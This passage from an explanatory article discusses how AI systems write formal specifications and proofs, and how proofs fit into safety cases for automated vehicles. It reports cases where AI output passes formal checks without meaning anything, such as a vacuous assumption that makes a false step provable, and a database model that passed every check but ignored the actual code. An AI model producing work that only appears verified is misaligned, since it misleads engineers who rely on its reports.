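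Writing a program and proving it correct doesn't reliably expose such errors. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three systems, proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be worthless, because CLEVER's definition of equivalence holds for any two specifications that no program can meet. Sosso and colleagues found two such proofs.

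Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 98.8 per cent of the problems over several attempts, and single runs of the three AI systems produced valid specifications for 75 to 98 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence than the 80 errors, because the AI systems themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's output. In a further 13 cases the English wording allowed two defensible readings, which differed most often over inputs at the edge of what the program should handle. A braking rule raises the same kind of question when the gap exactly equals the safe distance.

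Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give less encouraging figures for harder tasks. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the problem seeming difficult, but the figures come from other groups. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of one AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, though only 60.5 per cent matched the original's meaning. When another group asked Claude to model the code of an existing database, the result passed every check, but it was essentially the textbook algorithm on which the database is based and had little to do with the actual code.

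In another of their examples, an AI system had to formalise the incorrect step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the formal version of the step can be proved.

The two sets of results are compatible. CLEVER's problems are short, self-contained and adapted from a public 2021 set, whereas describing an existing system requires finding out what it does. Specifying a driving controller is closer to the second task. An AI system asked to model a particular car's braking software might well return the RSS rule from the 2017 paper, and a proof about that rule would not establish anything about the car.

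Sosso and colleagues recommend testing specifications before proving anything about them, and requiring a program that has been shown to meet each one. For a driving rule, an engineer could require a simple controller that satisfies the specification and a deliberately faulty one that fails it, such as a controller that accelerates towards an obstacle one metre away.

### What a safety case needs from a proof

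The UL 4600 standard for automated vehicles calls for a safety case that breaks the claim that a vehicle is safe enough into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a proof alone would not satisfy the standard. UN Regulation No. 157, the 2021 UNECE rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A theorem about foreseeable behaviour fits this requirement, but someone still has to show which behaviour is foreseeable.

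According to Ghalan and colleagues, operators test, fix what fails and assemble the results into a safety case. They think existing standards are poorly suited to learned driving, because the standards rely on engineers listing the ways a component can fail, and the networks that drive best are the hardest to analyze that way. They present their own method as one part of a safety case and "not a substitute for one".

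For the following-distance theorem, the division of labour could look like this. The safety case claims that the car doesn't hit the vehicle in front. The proof supports one step, from the assumptions to that conclusion, and each assumption becomes a claim that needs evidence of its own:

- Brake tests on different surfaces and at different temperatures support the guaranteed braking rate.
- Timing measurements on the car's own computer support the response time.
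- Recorded drives show how often the software picks the wrong leader.
- Traffic data show how hard other people brake and how closely they cut in.
- A refinement proof or a runtime monitor connects the verified rule to the code in the car.

Tests can supply most of this evidence, but they don't show which conditions the whole argument relies on. A proof does that better, because a proof assistant won't accept the conclusion while a condition the model needs is missing. Someone who knows about cars still has to supply the conditions that the model leaves out, such as the length of the cars.

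The proof also shows how much work a change requires. If a supplier fits different brake pads, engineers repeat the brake tests but don't have to change the theorem. With a new camera system, they have to collect the recordings again.

Someone has to keep checking a proof's assumptions after the cars are on sale. In the 2024 exchange, Dietterich recommended *Engineering a Safer World* by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organisation must actively maintain. He thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the team responsible for this. A safety case built on a proof therefore has to specify who will check each assumption and what the company will do with its cars when one turns out to be false.
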